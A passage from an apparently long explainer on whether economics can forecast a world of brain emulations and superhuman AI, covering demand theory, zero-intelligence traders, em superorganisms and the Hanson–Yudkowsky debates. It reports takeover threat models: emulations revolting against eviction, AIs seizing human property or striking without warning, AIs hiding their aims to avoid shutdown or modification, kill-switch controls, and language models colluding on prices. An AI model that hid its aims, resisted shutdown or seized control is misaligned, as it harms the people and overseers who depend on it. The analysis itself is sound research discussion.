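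New minds would be a bigger change than a new policy. Lucas expected β to be fairly stable across economies at a similar level of development, because it reflects how well goods can be stored and how willing people are to work more today and less tomorrow. A person can shift only a limited number of working hours from one day to another, but an em could run a hundred copies on a busy day and pause them all the next, so β might be many times as large even if nobody's expectations changed. Emulation would change both the tastes and the technology on which Lucas wanted to base forecasts.

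### Friedman's defence

Economists have long known that people don't reason like the agents in their models. Their usual defence comes from Milton Friedman, who argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1966, first published in 1953) that the only relevant test of a theory is whether it predicts well enough for the purpose in hand. By that test, a theory that assumes managers calculate marginal cost is good if firms set prices and output as if they did, even if no manager ever does the calculation. Friedman thought that asking managers how they decide was a poor way to test such a theory, and compared it to asking octogenarians why they have lived so long.

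This seems to favour Hanson. If economics works for people despite its poor account of their psychology, not knowing how ems think may not matter much. But Friedman's test requires checkable predictions, and nobody can check any about ems yet.

Friedman's own example of falling bodies illustrates the difficulty. The formula for a fall in a vacuum works well for a ball dropped from a roof and very badly for a feather. It also fails noticeably for a ball falling from 30,000 feet to 20,000, although the air is thinner at that height. Friedman concluded that a statement of where the formula works is an essential part of the hypothesis, and that people extend that statement as they gain experience.

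The stated scope of economics is human beings, but an economist who knows why a prediction works has some idea of whether it will work for a different kind of mind. Similarly, a physicist who understood air resistance could have predicted that a feather would fall slowly before anyone dropped one.

### Markets without much thought

In 1962 the Chicago economist Gary Becker showed how little one of the best-known predictions needs. Suppose a shopper has $100 to spend on coffee and one other good. She picks a point at random on her budget line, the set of all combinations that cost exactly $100. If a bag of coffee costs p dollars, she can buy at most 100 ÷ p bags. Every amount from zero to that maximum is equally likely, so on average she buys half the maximum:

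average purchases = 50 ÷ p

A shopper who never compares anything buys 25 bags on average at $2 and ten at $5, so her demand curve still slopes down. Fresh Economic Thinking quotes Becker's conclusion that such curves follow from "a general principle which includes a wide class of irrational behavior as well".

A price rise also makes the shopper poorer, but Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, notes that Becker's result still holds for compensated demand, which removes that influence. For example, if both goods cost $1, she buys 50 of each on average. Coffee then doubles in price and somebody gives her $50, just enough to afford her old average basket. She now has $150 and could buy at most 75 bags of coffee, so her average falls to 37.5.

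A careful shopper who always spends half her money on coffee has exactly the same demand curve. With 10,000 random shoppers and a price of $2, average purchases would be within 0.3 bags of 25 about 19 times out of 20. Researchers therefore have to study individuals, not just total sales, to tell who is careful and who is random. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used Becker's random choice for this purpose.

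From the budget line, an economist can predict that shoppers will buy less of a good when its price rises, but not how much less. If the price rises by a fifth, shoppers who choose at random within their budget buy a sixth less, whatever the good. Real people hardly cut back on salt when its price rises, but they readily switch to another brand of biscuit when their usual one becomes more expensive. An economist studying ems can still assume that demand falls as price rises, but has to measure again by how much.

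*Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois 2009) recounts an objection that Israel Kirzner made at the time. Kirzner thought Becker had not eliminated rationality, because Becker's shoppers take prices as given. Someone has to set those prices, and doing so might require reasoning.

Random traders can set market prices too. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) compared human traders with programs that made random offers. In *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), Sunder recalls that the work grew out of a course on program trading. Six buyers and six sellers traded an unnamed good in a double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out offers until a bid and an offer cross. Each trader knew only their own values or costs. Supply and demand crossed at $82 to $86, and the students' prices soon settled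 there. The students' programs also reached that range, though their prices varied more.

The students then asked their teachers for a program to compete against, and got one that was a single line long. Its sellers asked a random price between their cost and $200, and its buyers bid a random price between zero and what the good was worth to them. These traders had no memory and learned nothing; they just couldn't offer to trade at a loss. Prices still ended up near the predicted range, and the traders captured about 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this and never found one.

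The pairs with the most to gain tend to trade early, so the traders who remain have values and costs closer to $84. A buyer who values the good at $150 will bid above $84 in 44 percent of her attempts, compared with 7 percent for one who values it at $90 and none for one who values it at $80. Similarly, a seller with a cost of $34 will ask less than $84 in 30 percent of attempts, compared with 3 percent for one with a cost of $80.

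Much of the random traders' success comes from the ban on losses. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that without it prices did not converge and the traders captured less of the gains from trade. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces the original results and finds that they also depend crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the auction rules. Ladley also reports that efficiency drops when traders can take part in several linked markets. Since a real economy consists of linked markets, random traders probably could not run one.

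Firms may need little foresight either. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving next week without knowing their plans. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will move too, although no driver has changed course. Similarly, only firms that make money survive, whatever their managers intended.

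Alchian warns against admiring surviving firms too much. He borrows an example in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. An old firm may likewise have survived by luck. A firm also needs only to beat its actual rivals, so it can survive while performing poorly if they do worse.

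Alchian's argument works only if his travellers try different roads. If a thousand people choose at random among ten roads, only one of which has petrol, about a hundred will find it. If all thousand are copies of one person and choose the same road, there is a nine in ten chance that none of them will. Firms that all take advice from the same AI model could likewise fail in the same way, leaving no better firms to survive. Hanson relies on selection to predict which ems will be common, so his forecast is more reliable if many different people are copied.

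*Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, argues that demand curves reflect capitalist institutions, such as budgets and bankruptcy, rather than how people choose. Different institutions would therefore produce a different economics, a conclusion the author admits would have horrified Becker. On this view, whether machines will have to pay for what they take matters more to a forecast than whether they reason as we do.

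Economists judge whether a change makes people better off partly by what those people choose to buy, but, as the same post points out, a random shopper's purchases are no evidence of her welfare. We might correctly predict how much computing a population of ems would buy at half the price and still have no idea whether it did them any good.

### Habits measured in people

The claims that forecasters want to carry over can be sorted by what they depend on.

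| Claim | What it depends on | With new minds |
|---|---|---|
| People buy less of a good when its price rises | Budgets | The direction holds, but the size needs measuring |
| Auctions move goods to those who value them most | The auction's rules and a refusal to trade at a loss | Holds in simple auctions |
| Profitable kinds of firm spread | Variety, and losses that close firms | Holds if firms differ |
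| Copied workers earn little more than they cost to run | Cheap copying and several competing owners | Holds unless copies act together |
| Households save a certain share of income | Patience, lifespan and fear of bad years | Needs measuring |
| People work a certain number of hours | Fatigue and the taste for leisure | Needs measuring |
| Families have a certain number of children | Biology, custom and the cost of a child | Needs measuring |

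The last three have changed even among humans. Thomas Malthus expected people who earned more to have more children. That described the past reasonably well when he wrote, but birth rates have since fallen as countries have grown richer. Workers in rich countries put in roughly 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and well under 2,000 now, because they have taken part of their higher pay as free time. These relationships shifted this far while human brains stayed the same, so economists have no good reason to apply today's figures to ems.

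Selection can sometimes let economists predict behavior without knowing agents' initial preferences. Suppose two groups of ems start with equal wealth and earn 5 percent a year. One reinvests all its earnings and the other spends half. After a century the first group's wealth has grown 131-fold and the second's about 12-fold, so the first owns 92 percent of the total. An economist could predict that patient minds would own most of the wealth without knowing how patient the average em was at the start. The first group's wealth doubles about seven times in that century. If the return on wealth kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, the same change would take about seven months.

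This works only if the patient group keeps its property and its later copies stay patient. The second condition is easier to meet with software than with heirs, because someone can save a patient mind and restore it later. Caplan's question about who gets copied applies here too. If owners had picked or edited people to enjoy long hours, the hours of ordinary workers would be a poor guide to how much those people would work.

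### Copies that act as one

Copying may also change how many agents there are. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related ems whose members will each accept deletion for shared aims.

A superorganism's main advantage is that it can copy and delete ems freely. A person's output varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom. Hanson's ems also make short-lived copies, but a superorganism could save an em at its best and start every copy from that point. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best performers and delete the rest. An em that cared about its own survival would resist both practices.

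The same methods could produce loyal workers. Experimenters would test copies of an em in staged situations and inspect its software to learn what it was loyal to. Experience might later change its values, but a copy that agrees to end after a short time would not exist long enough for that to happen.

Few people today would volunteer, but a superorganism needs only a few founders. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who holds that view might see little harm in being replaced by a copy from the night before. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

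Low wages would make the advantage decisive. The copied accountants each cost $4,000 a year to run. If a superorganism gets twice as much work out of the same computer, competition between superorganisms would cut the price of a year of one accountant's work to $2,000. An accountant who insisted on staying alive between tasks could then no longer cover her $4,000 running cost.

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that achieving shared values requires large tradeoffs. Animals and human organisations achieve a lot of loyalty in small groups such as teams, but much less at the scale of a nation. Copies that specialise in different jobs will grow less alike, and it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into one mind. A superorganism could avoid this by always returning to the same saved em, but that em would be fairly good at everything and worse at each job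 than a specialist. Evolution has also had a long time to make humans loyal to their teams, so pushing loyalty further would probably reduce some other ability, such as mental agility.

Hanson also thinks ems could get most of the gains from ordinary contracts. Before being copied, an em can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its way. Ems need property rights anyway to protect them from other people's copies, so applying the same rights among copies of one person takes little extra effort.

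One of his readers noticed that shared values aren't enough to prevent conflict. If every copy cares above all about its own survival, the copies have identical values but will still fight over the last computer. To avoid this, they would have to value the group above themselves. Shulman argues that they might come to do so, because an em that cares equally about two future copies of itself will want them to care about each other as much as about themselves, and will train them to.

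The disagreement matters for wages. Hanson's forecast needs many competitors, and two million accountants look like plenty. But if they belong to five superorganisms, there are five competitors. A standard model by the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot shows what happens if each superorganism decides how many copies to run, taking the others' numbers as given. Employers still spend $8 billion a year on accountants, and the wage is

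wage = running cost × n ÷ (n − 1)

where n is the number of superorganisms.

| Superorganisms | Accountants at work | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 | $8,000 |
| 5 | 1,600,000 | $5,000 |
| 20 | 1,900,000 | $4,211 |
| 1,000 | 1,998,000 | $4,004 |

Hanson's forecast that wages will fall close to running costs can hold even if the copies in each clan act as a single agent. Five such clans competing in an occupation are enough to bring the wage within a quarter of running costs. The forecast fails if one clan controls an occupation, or if a few agree to limit the number of copies. Hanson expects about a thousand clans to earn most wages across the whole economy, but some occupations might have very few of them.

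### Would machines become textbook agents?

Designed minds need not have human habits, but they might still have something in common. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system able to improve itself would come to resemble the rational agent of economics textbooks. Suppose a program prefers an office in Rome to one in Madrid, Paris to Rome, and Madrid to Paris. If it will pay $100 for each move, it spends $300 to return to where it started. A program that could inspect and rewrite its own code would have reason to remove this circular preference.

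After enough repairs like this, the program's preferences would fit a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the program always picks the action with the highest expected number. Omohundro's machines would then fit economic theory better than people do.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that some utility function fits any behaviour. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that ranks twitching highest. If all we know about a machine is that it maximises something, we can't predict what it will buy. The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different problem. A program may neither prefer one of two offices nor be indifferent between them, which a textbook agent isn't allowed to do. It can still avoid ever losing money if it refuses any option that is worse than one it turned down earlier.

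Omohundro's argument is most convincing for mistakes that are frequent and seriously harmful to the machine making them, especially in a market where others will exploit them. A machine may never repair a flaw that does it no harm. Economists also can infer little about a machine's aims from its consistency. A machine that wants as many computers as possible and one that wants to build a single museum and then stop could both be perfectly rational, but the first would save nearly everything it earned and the second would retire. Economists would therefore still have to find out how much such machines save and work.

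### Language models in markets

Hanson told Wright that anyone curious about future minds should look at existing software and ask which of its differences from human minds are likely to last. Researchers can now do this with agents based on language models.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which assistants deal with services. The best models came close to the largest possible total benefit, but only when search worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first proposal, which made a quick response worth 10 to 30 times as much as good quality.

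Gode and Sunder's random traders did so well partly because a double auction automatically matches the highest bid with the lowest offer. In the simulated market, an assistant has to find and compare offers itself, so its bias affects the result. A marketplace that held back all proposals until a deadline should remove much of the reward for speed, without any change to the models.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues found another weakness when they had language models bargain with each other over consumer goods. Some models got much better deals than others, and some buyers spent more than they had, which Becker's result assumes is impossible. Shops stop human shoppers from overspending at the till, and a company that gives an agent its credit card will need an equally strict control.

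Pricing experiments are more worrying for forecasts that depend on competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let language models set prices for rival firms over hundreds of rounds. The models soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Small differences in the wording of their instructions changed the size of the mark-up. Much as Lucas would have expected, an economist could not have relied on a mark-up measured under one set of instructions to predict prices under another.

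These agents are a long way from superintelligence. They learned from human writing and may have picked up human habits from it. They act for somebody else, own nothing and can't go bankrupt, so the experiments don't test selection. Their abilities are changing so quickly that a bias found in 2025 may already be gone.

Still, some of these findings are more likely to last than others. Taking the first offer costs the customer money, and developers can measure this habit and train it away. High prices profit whoever runs the agents, so they have little reason to correct them, and more capable agents may be better at keeping prices high. If five superorganisms of accountants could keep wages high in the same way, they would earn well above the $5,000 that Cournot's model gives.

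## Whether property and trade would survive

Most economic forecasts assume that people keep contracts and that taking things by force is unprofitable. They assume, for example, that clans of accountants that collude will overcharge their customers but won't take their houses. In a rich country with courts and police, these assumptions are so nearly true that economists seldom mention them. They might stop being true if minds far more capable than ours did most of the world's work.

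### What trade promises

Some people expect trade to protect us because of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo described in 1817. He showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is worse at producing everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person and an AI make hamburgers and cat videos, and compares how much energy each needs to make them.

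| | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The AI uses far less energy than the person to make either a hamburger or a video. But the AI could make four hamburgers with the energy it uses for one video, while the person could make only one. If the person trades a video for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Any rate between one and four hamburgers per video leaves both better off.

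The AI saves only 10 joules, though, and dealing with a person takes energy too. Suppose that for each video the AI spends 3 joules training the person, 4 supervising the work and 4 keeping a project open while it waits.

| How the AI gets a video | Total cost to the AI |
|---|---|
| Makes it | 20 joules |
| Buys it for two hamburgers | 10 joules |
| Buys it and pays for training | 13 joules |
| Also pays for supervision | 17 joules |
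| Also pays for the wait | 21 joules |

At 21 joules the AI is better off making its own videos. If the person cut the price to one hamburger, the AI's cost would fall to 16 joules, but the person would gain nothing from trading. If the extra costs rise above 15 joules, no price suits both. Waiting could easily be the largest of these costs, because an hour of human work is equivalent to about six weeks for an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person.

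In his 2008 post "Surprised by Brains", Yudkowsky imagines a believer and a sceptic arguing at a time when our ancestors could do little more than chip stone. The believer predicts that hominids will soon outdo evolution by building on each other's ideas. The sceptic cites Ricardo's law to argue that hominids will trade ideas with chimpanzees, even if chimpanzees are worse at everything. The believer answers that what a chimpanzee can give in return won't be worth the effort of explaining an idea to it. The sceptic is unconvinced because the two species share 95 percent of their genes.

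Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* cites Katja Grace's argument that we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't communicate with them. Ants could clean our pipes if we could tell them what we wanted. People, unlike ants and chimpanzees, can already communicate easily with AI systems, so explaining a task may take little effort. Supervising the work and waiting for it to be done would still take time.

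Even when both sides gain, the weaker side may not gain enough to live on. An article on Econlib points out that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the benefits are distributed. If the person can make one video a day, she earns at most four hamburgers a day. She may not even be able to afford the 10,000 joules she needs to make the video, because the AI can make 2,000 hamburgers with the same energy and will outbid her unless she already owns it. Ricardo's comparison assumes that each side can fall back on its own resources.

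The theorem also doesn't rule out theft. The AI saves ten joules by trading for a video, but if it took the owner's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes a later essay in which Yudkowsky says Ricardo's law doesn't guarantee that horses will avoid being sent to the glue factory once there are cars, or that Europeans will get richer by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. He writes that the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more than the land they lived on.

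Someone who owns energy can do better by selling it to the AI than by making videos, and she can live very well on the proceeds. Hanson similarly expects humans to live off what they own, so his forecast for them depends on whether their property is safe.

### Hanson's case for shared rules

In a passage of *The Age of Em* quoted in *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson calls it a reasonable hope that ordinary humans will become the retirees of the em world. Ems may be reluctant to rob or kill humans if both groups rely on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if many ems still have social ties to humans. For example, an em who owns shares in a company has reason to worry if a court can cancel a human's shares in it.

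Hanson's argument also depends on there being many competitors. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his view that some AI ventures would occasionally suffer the equivalent of a coup, but that humans as a whole would still do fine if each venture were only a small part of the world.

Hanson's argument doesn't depend on ems or AIs being kind. Yudkowsky had written that an economy of genuinely selfish humans would fall apart, or at least spend vastly more on policing. In "Are AIs *Homo Economicus*?", Hanson replied that economists routinely model selfish agents and understand how they cooperate. He thought such agents might spend somewhat more on policing, but not vastly more.

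But he doesn't expect every kind of property to be safe. In "Two Visions of Heritage", he writes that a few companies could in theory own every word and charge for its use, but nobody would enforce such a system. He says the same of a future system that gave most income to a few "ancients" left over from an earlier age. More limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, would probably last because people would need them to keep peace among themselves. Even a tiny fraction of so much wealth would be plenty for the ancients to live on.

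Hanson expects nobody to enforce lopsided claims. That is hard to reconcile with his view that humans could own most of the em world at the start of the em era, which would be close to such a claim. Yudkowsky asked him to explain step by step how a poor majority of AIs would reject and replace a legal system that upheld such claims. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about rebellion against legacies. He needs to explain how the majority would cancel the largest claims without cancelling the rest.

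Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, shares much of Hanson's optimism. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he argues that an AI without rights has a reason to hide its aims, because whoever controls it might shut it down or modify it. An AI with legal rights could state its aims openly and bargain for what it wanted. Barnett also thinks a takeover would be risky, each extra ally would make exposure more likely, and war usually wastes more than compromise does. He doesn't expect humans to stay in charge, though. He expects those who don't upgrade their minds to retire in comfort with a shrinking share of wealth and power.

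Barnett's argument is strongest while AIs could lose a fight. As AIs become more capable, humans are less likely to defeat them, and the main remaining deterrent might be other AIs.

### A small risk, repeated

Caplan disputes Hanson's hope because even a small risk in each generation of ems would add up quickly in human time. Ems run so fast that they experience thousands of years in one human year. If each generation has only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humans' property, Caplan says, the chance over one human year is around 40 percent.

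The chance that one generation leaves humans alone is 0.995. The chance that n generations in a row do so is 0.995ⁿ, so

chance of seizure = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

| Em generations per human year | Chance of seizure within the year |
|---|---|
| 40 | 18% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |

Caplan's figure requires about a hundred generations. Ems that think a thousand times as fast as humans would fit only forty 25-year generations into a year. That would lower the risk of losing everything within a year to 18 percent, which is still high.

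Hanson didn't dispute the calculation, but answered that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could, and that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". He expects the em era to last only a year or two by human clocks, and says he can tell us little about what follows. Caplan replied that his argument implied humans would probably be wiped out within a year, and asked what was wrong with it.

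One answer is that the risk may change from one generation to the next. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the shared legal system is solid and ems never seize anything, and a 10 percent chance that it is fragile and each generation has a 5 percent chance of seizing everything. The risk in the first generation is still 0.5 percent, but over a hundred generations it adds up to only about 10 percent, because there is no risk if the system is solid. But the risk could rise as ems lose their ties to living humans. Caplan also treats seizure as if it meant extermination, and even on his own figures neither is more likely than not. Still, he is right that institutions which have lasted for centuries may not last long in human time if the people running them live a thousand times as fast.

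### Evicting the Alices

Human savings would also depend on ems who obey the rules even when doing so would kill them. Carl Shulman asks why they would in "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", written during the 2008 debate. He imagines millions of copies of a programmer called Alice on a Google server farm. They own nothing and earn barely enough to rent their hardware. Then a new programming language replaces the one they know, and copies of Bob, a programmer who has learned it, take over the work.

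The Alices know that Google will soon evict them, which means death. Most other ems expect to be evicted one day too, so the Alices have many possible allies. Shulman points out that the capacity for violence often depends more on numbers, ability and weapons than on legal ownership. He concludes that ems will probably take their owners' capital unless somebody can reliably make them obey. But anyone who could make whole lineages accept death could also use obedient ems to take over the world.

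Hanson replied in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He said that people with ordinary personalities, living in poor societies, have accepted mass slavery, the starvation of the poor and the killing of old people who could no longer work. We find this repugnant partly because we are rich enough to afford other attitudes. He added that lenders would see revolts coming and take precautions. They could:

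- promise each em a cheap retirement at slow speed
- fit the hardware with devices that track it and switch it off
- bring in better workers gradually, so that rebels have no obvious moment to act
- avoid keeping many copies that will become obsolete together in one place
- train copies of the same em in several different skills
- choose ems that haven't revolted, even in simulated revolts
- let other copies of the same em own the hardware and do the evicting

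Shulman agreed that such methods could work, but thought this supported his own argument that Hanson's scenario requires powerful means of control. He asked how likely Hanson thought it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would use them to take over the world. Hanson gave no figure, but replied that lenders already repossess cars and employers check applicants' records, and that neither practice seems remotely enough to produce a world dictatorship.

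Those comparisons understate how harsh the methods are. Repossessing a car doesn't kill the driver, and no employer today can put an applicant through a thousand simulated revolts. But Shulman doesn't show that anyone could take over the world with these methods. That would require defeating everyone else's emulations, whereas a lender only has to control its own borrowers.

Cheap retirement would remove much of the motive to revolt. Even if some revolts happened, the wage forecast might not change much. If lenders lost 5 percent of their $10,000 computers to rebels each year, they would have to charge about $500 more in annual rent for each computer, which would raise the cost of running a copied accountant from $4,000 to $4,500. Members of Shulman's superorganisms accept deletion willingly, but a superorganism whose aims didn't include respecting human property could be more dangerous to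 human owners than the Alices.

### Laws without humans

Yudkowsky didn't think many competing AIs would be much safer for us than one. He expected them to easily coordinate to cut humans out of their legal systems. He thought an AI could inspect its advisers' source code and watch all its investments at once, while a person has to trust advisers and managers whose thoughts are hidden.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares our position to that of animals. Human societies enforce contracts between people but give animals no protection beyond what human values call for. AIs might likewise enforce contracts among themselves and leave us out.

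Assadi argues in detail against this possibility. He describes secure property as a focal point, a rule that people keep because each expects the others to keep it. Alaska, for example, is worth about $1 trillion, not counting federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take all of it, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because the seizure would destroy everyone else's trust that their own property is secure. Similarly, AIs that robbed humans would have to wonder which of them would be robbed next, even if human labour had become worthless.

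He names three ways this protection could fail. A single AI could outgrow everyone else, AIs could become so good at coordinating that they no longer needed property, or they could agree on a new rule that protects only AIs. He gives a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI software will rapidly improve itself on fixed hardware, which might produce a single dominant AI. He doubts that AIs will coordinate perfectly, because even fully rational parties can fail to reach a deal when they can't verify each other's strength or bind themselves to keep their word. Sharing code wouldn't fully solve this, because neural networks are hard to understand, even for the AIs that run on them.

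Assadi thinks the rule that protects only AIs is more likely if a separate and powerful society of AIs suddenly meets ours. He compares this to the arrival of Europeans in Tasmania, which rising seas had cut off from Australia some 12,000 years earlier. Tasmania had no authorities to negotiate with, and the Europeans killed many of its inhabitants and sent the rest to a penal colony. If AIs instead develop gradually inside human companies, he expects something closer to the relationship between Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach, who rely on the same law even though Amazon is far better organised.

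Alaska is a weaker example than it seems because Alaskans are citizens like everyone else, so robbing them would alarm every other state. When the United States took land from Native Americans, settlers didn't conclude that their own farms would be taken too. Assadi argues that breaking treaties hurt the United States by making other tribes less willing to negotiate, but that is different from making people lose confidence in property generally. Jean-Paul Carvalho, an Oxford economist who writes about the political economy of AI, considers colonialism's cultural devastation of indigenous societies the closest precedent.

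To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose that seizing all human property would make AIs so nervous that they lost 5 percent of their own wealth by paying for guards and abandoning investments.

| Human share of all wealth | AIs' gain from seizing it | AIs' loss from insecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 1 | 4.95 |

Here AIs gain from seizing human property when humans own half of everything or a tenth, but not when they own a hundredth. Humans would be safest if they owned little, which fits Hanson's idea that modest rights would outlast large ones. But if AIs regarded humans as a special case and felt no less secure after robbing them, the AIs would lose nothing by it, and even that hundredth would be worth taking.

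### Raiding and trading in economic models

Some economic models treat property as insecure. In a standard model of conflict, developed by Jack Hirshleifer, Stergios Skaperdas and others, each side divides its resources between producing things and arming itself. The two sides then split everything they produced in proportion to their arms.

If two sides each start with 100 units, each does best to spend 50 on arms when the other does the same. Total output is then 100 instead of 200, and each side ends up with 50. Both would be better off under a law they could trust, but neither can safely disarm alone.

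If one side's weapons are a hundred times as effective as the other's, the weaker side spends 91 units on arms and the stronger side spends only 9. The stronger side then takes ten-elevenths of the remaining output, or 91 units. That is still less than the 100 it would have had in peace, because the weaker side spent nearly everything on arms and left little to take.

But this restraint depends on the weaker side having time to arm. If it suspects nothing and doesn't arm, the stronger side can spend one unit on arms and take the other 199. An AI that could strike without warning would therefore have much more to gain from an attack than one whose preparations people would notice.

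*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) adds the problem of mutual suspicion. Humans choose whether to trust an AI or try to shut it down, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If a trusted AI does better by cooperating, peace and conflict are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. If the AI would gain from seizing control even when humans trust it, only conflict is stable. Expecting an imminent human attack can also give the AI more reason to fight. Barnett's proposal for AI rights is meant to make cooperation more beneficial, so that peace remains a stable outcome.

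*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites older research on the choice between raiding and trading, including "Raid or trade?", a model of relations between white settlers and Native Americans. Economists have theories for a world without secure property, but to apply them they would need to know how effective each side's weapons were and how much warning the victims would get. Nobody can estimate either for superintelligence from data on human economies.

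### Forecasts that assume survival

In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Shapira objects that Hanson describes worlds in which superhuman AI exists and hasn't slaughtered us. Shapira says that if anyone ever gets to study such a world, his own most important claims about AI will already have proved wrong. Hanson's account of humans living as retirees therefore can't reassure someone who doubts that humans would survive. Shapira acknowledges that Hanson has separate arguments against a sudden takeover, and the reassurance has to come from those.

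Economists who study policy often assume that property will survive. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a sufficiently capable AI may seize all physical capital and set human incomes as it likes, possibly at zero, which would make redistribution policies irrelevant. It then explicitly assumes that humanity avoids this and analyses policies on that basis. That is a reasonable way to study taxes, as long as readers don't mistake the result for an overall forecast. If a paper predicts that incomes will rise tenfold provided property survives, and property has a 70 percent chance of surviving, the paper implies a 70 percent chance of a tenfold rise and makes no prediction for the other 30 percent.

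How much a forecast depends on secure human property varies a great deal:

| Forecast | If AIs or ems seized human property |
|---|---|
| Human labour loses most of its value | Still likely, since machines would do the work more cheaply |
| Output grows much faster | Possible, if the fighting doesn't destroy too much |
| Em wages fall close to running costs | Possible, if ems still compete and lenders can still collect |
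| Signal delays keep fast ems close together | Unaffected |
| Humans live well on their investments | Fails |
| Governments replace lost wages with taxes on capital | Fails |

Saving is the usual advice for people who expect their wages to collapse. Under Hanson's growth forecast, even a small shareholding could soon support a family, but only if the courts still recognise the shares.

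## How the forecasts have fared so far

Nobody can yet check whether ems would work for subsistence wages or whether a superintelligence would respect property. But when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated foom, they also made conflicting predictions about how AI would develop along the way, and some of those are now testable. In 2023 a reviewer scored them.

The reviewer took predictions from a single source to avoid picking examples that favored Hanson or Yudkowsky. That source was the 700-page collection of their debate, which includes a live argument from 2011 and essays up to 2013. The reviewer kept only predictions on which strong evidence had since appeared, and mostly ones that either man had made more than once. The reviewer then gave a point to whichever view would have left someone who believed it less surprised by events. The procedure is sensible, but the reviewer skimmed parts of the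 book and may have missed some predictions.

### Five verdicts

Yudkowsky was most clearly right about Cyc, a database of facts that programmers enter by hand in a logical language, with software that draws conclusions from them. Hanson thought AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, and he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's contents. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing. He suggested testing what an AI system could still do after its English names were replaced with random symbols. A chess program would play as well as before, but Cyc's entry for Bob the engineer would be one meaningless symbol linked to another. Today's language models can do far more than Cyc and never needed its database.

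Hanson also expected AI systems that could use Cyc to arrive well before systems that could learn from ordinary human writing, but the latter came first. This error is more serious than backing the wrong project, because Hanson thought the main obstacle to AI was getting machines to know what people know.

Yudkowsky did better than Hanson, by a smaller margin, on whether AI or ems would come first. Hanson had thought ems slightly more likely, but both men were so unsure about dates that the reviewer gave the result little weight.

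Yudkowsky expected AI systems to have trouble sharing knowledge and improvements. He thought that even two systems of the same design would end up with thoughts in different languages if they learned about apples separately. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many varieties and then converge, as cars did after early experiments with steam. By 2023 most leading AI systems used the transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and an improvement to it could help with speech, images and text. The reviewer's two verdicts on this disagreement both favored Hanson.

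Hanson earned his third point on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Hanson credited most progress in AI to hardware becoming cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power researchers used for training doubled about every six months, a roughly 65,000-fold increase over eight years.

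That made the score three to two. The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but thought a reader could reasonably call it a draw or a much clearer win.

Some questions were too vague to score. Yudkowsky expected a handful of deep insights to separate the AI of the time from human-level AI, while Hanson expected thousands of small ones. The reviewer thought progress looked more like Hanson's picture, but that the transformer's simplicity fit Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky later recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without a part of the brain for it, so a general AI should not need separate engineering for each skill. The reviewer searched the book for "car" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky did write that an AI capable of biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs, but that is a prediction about the breadth of an AI's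 abilities, not the simplicity of its design.

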